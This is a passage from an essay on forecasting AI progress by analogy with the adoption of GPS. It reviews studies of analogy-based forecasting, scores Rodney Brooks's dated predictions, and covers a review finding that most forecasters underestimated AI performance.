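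The structured method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, though it was still wrong more than half the time. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and conflicts may be harder or easier to predict than technologies. Their warning against stopping at one convenient analogy still applies to GPS. Their example is American regulators who approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar port in Wales, Milford Haven, had seemed safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

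A study of consumer electronics is closer to the case of AI. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) fitted the Bass model to 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders. They used the results to predict American sales of 21 later products, including smartphones and portable navigation devices. Every method they tested produced large errors. Averaging the results from several earlier products was more accurate than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six improved accuracy only slightly.

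That is a good reason not to rely on GPS alone, but a longer list of analogies might not give a clear answer. Solar power and early computer chips suggest that forecasters will underestimate AI, while nuclear power and the airspeed record suggest that they will overestimate it. Someone would still have to decide which of these cases AI most resembles.

### Brooks's own record

In 2017 Brooks doubted that AI performance would keep rising "by equal multiples on a regular basis", because he saw the success of deep learning as an isolated event. On METR's measure, performance has risen almost exactly that way since 2019, except that the rate increased in 2024. Brooks did expect further breakthroughs, and language models and reasoning models both needed new ideas. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that made today's language models possible, had appeared four months before his essay. But he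 was wrong to assume that unpredictable breakthroughs could not add up to steady growth.

Brooks's dated predictions have done better. On 1 January 2018 he published a list and promised to review it every year until 2050.

| Prediction | Situation by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
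| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks no earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models, which became prominent in 2023 |

Brooks concludes that the list has held up well and was, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is fair for the hardware, but the claim about language models is generous, because they are a form of deep learning and Brooks admits having no idea that they would be the next big thing.

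The scoring also favours cautious predictions. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year comes true if it happens late or never, so a pessimist will rarely be wrong. Brooks has since added a category for achievements that resemble what was promised but fall short of it, such as taxis that remote staff sometimes help. The category is reasonable for Waymo, but it gives him some discretion in scoring his own predictions. Even so, he has kept a public record of his forecasts for eight years, which few forecasters have done.

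### Most forecasters were too slow

Todd's October 2026 review of the previous 18 months reaches the opposite conclusion from Brooks's 2017 essay. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

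| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
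| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Todd and most forecasters | Small so far | Small so far |

The mathematics forecast is the most striking. More than 1,000 AI researchers made predictions in December 2024, and their median predicted date was about 28 years after the event occurred. Todd estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

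Todd explains two of the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that gains two points when its score is low may soon gain ten.

Todd had already argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and so had some interest in finding that others were too cautious. The forecasts are also not independent, because the same acceleration pushed up most of the results. But several of Todd's own forecasts were among the worst misses, and Naam, who is much more sceptical, agrees that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

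Forecast errors were largest for AI's performance, smaller for its uptake and absent for its effect on the economy. Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to AI's abilities, it would suggest that short-run forecasts were too high, but they were too low. The law is about effect, however, and the forecasters who expected little effect on the economy in the short run have been right so far.

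### Which AI forecasts GPS bears on

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world soon after. GPS is relevant only to the third claim. The table also covers some less dramatic forecasts.

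| Forecast | Does GPS bear on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons will keep doubling every few months | No | GPS uptake does not measure performance, and position accuracy had different limits |
| AI will automate AI research | No | GPS had no comparable feedback |
| Individuals will adopt useful AI products quickly | Yes, in favour | Soldiers, Japanese drivers and phone owners adopted GPS quickly once a suitable product existed |
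| Most businesses will reorganise around AI within a few years | Yes, against | Maps, cheap receivers and apps took years to follow the satellites |
| Robots will soon be common in homes and on roads | Yes, against | Robots also need costly equipment and local infrastructure |
| AI will never matter much to the economy | Yes, against | Most of the measured benefit of GPS came more than 30 years after the first satellite |

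GPS is evidence against rapid transformation, but only by AI roughly like today's. People had to draw the digital maps, design the phones and write the apps that GPS needed. A far more capable AI could do much of the equivalent work itself, which would shorten the delay. Deploying it would still require permission and funding, and would be slowed by factory owners who see no reason to replace machines that work.
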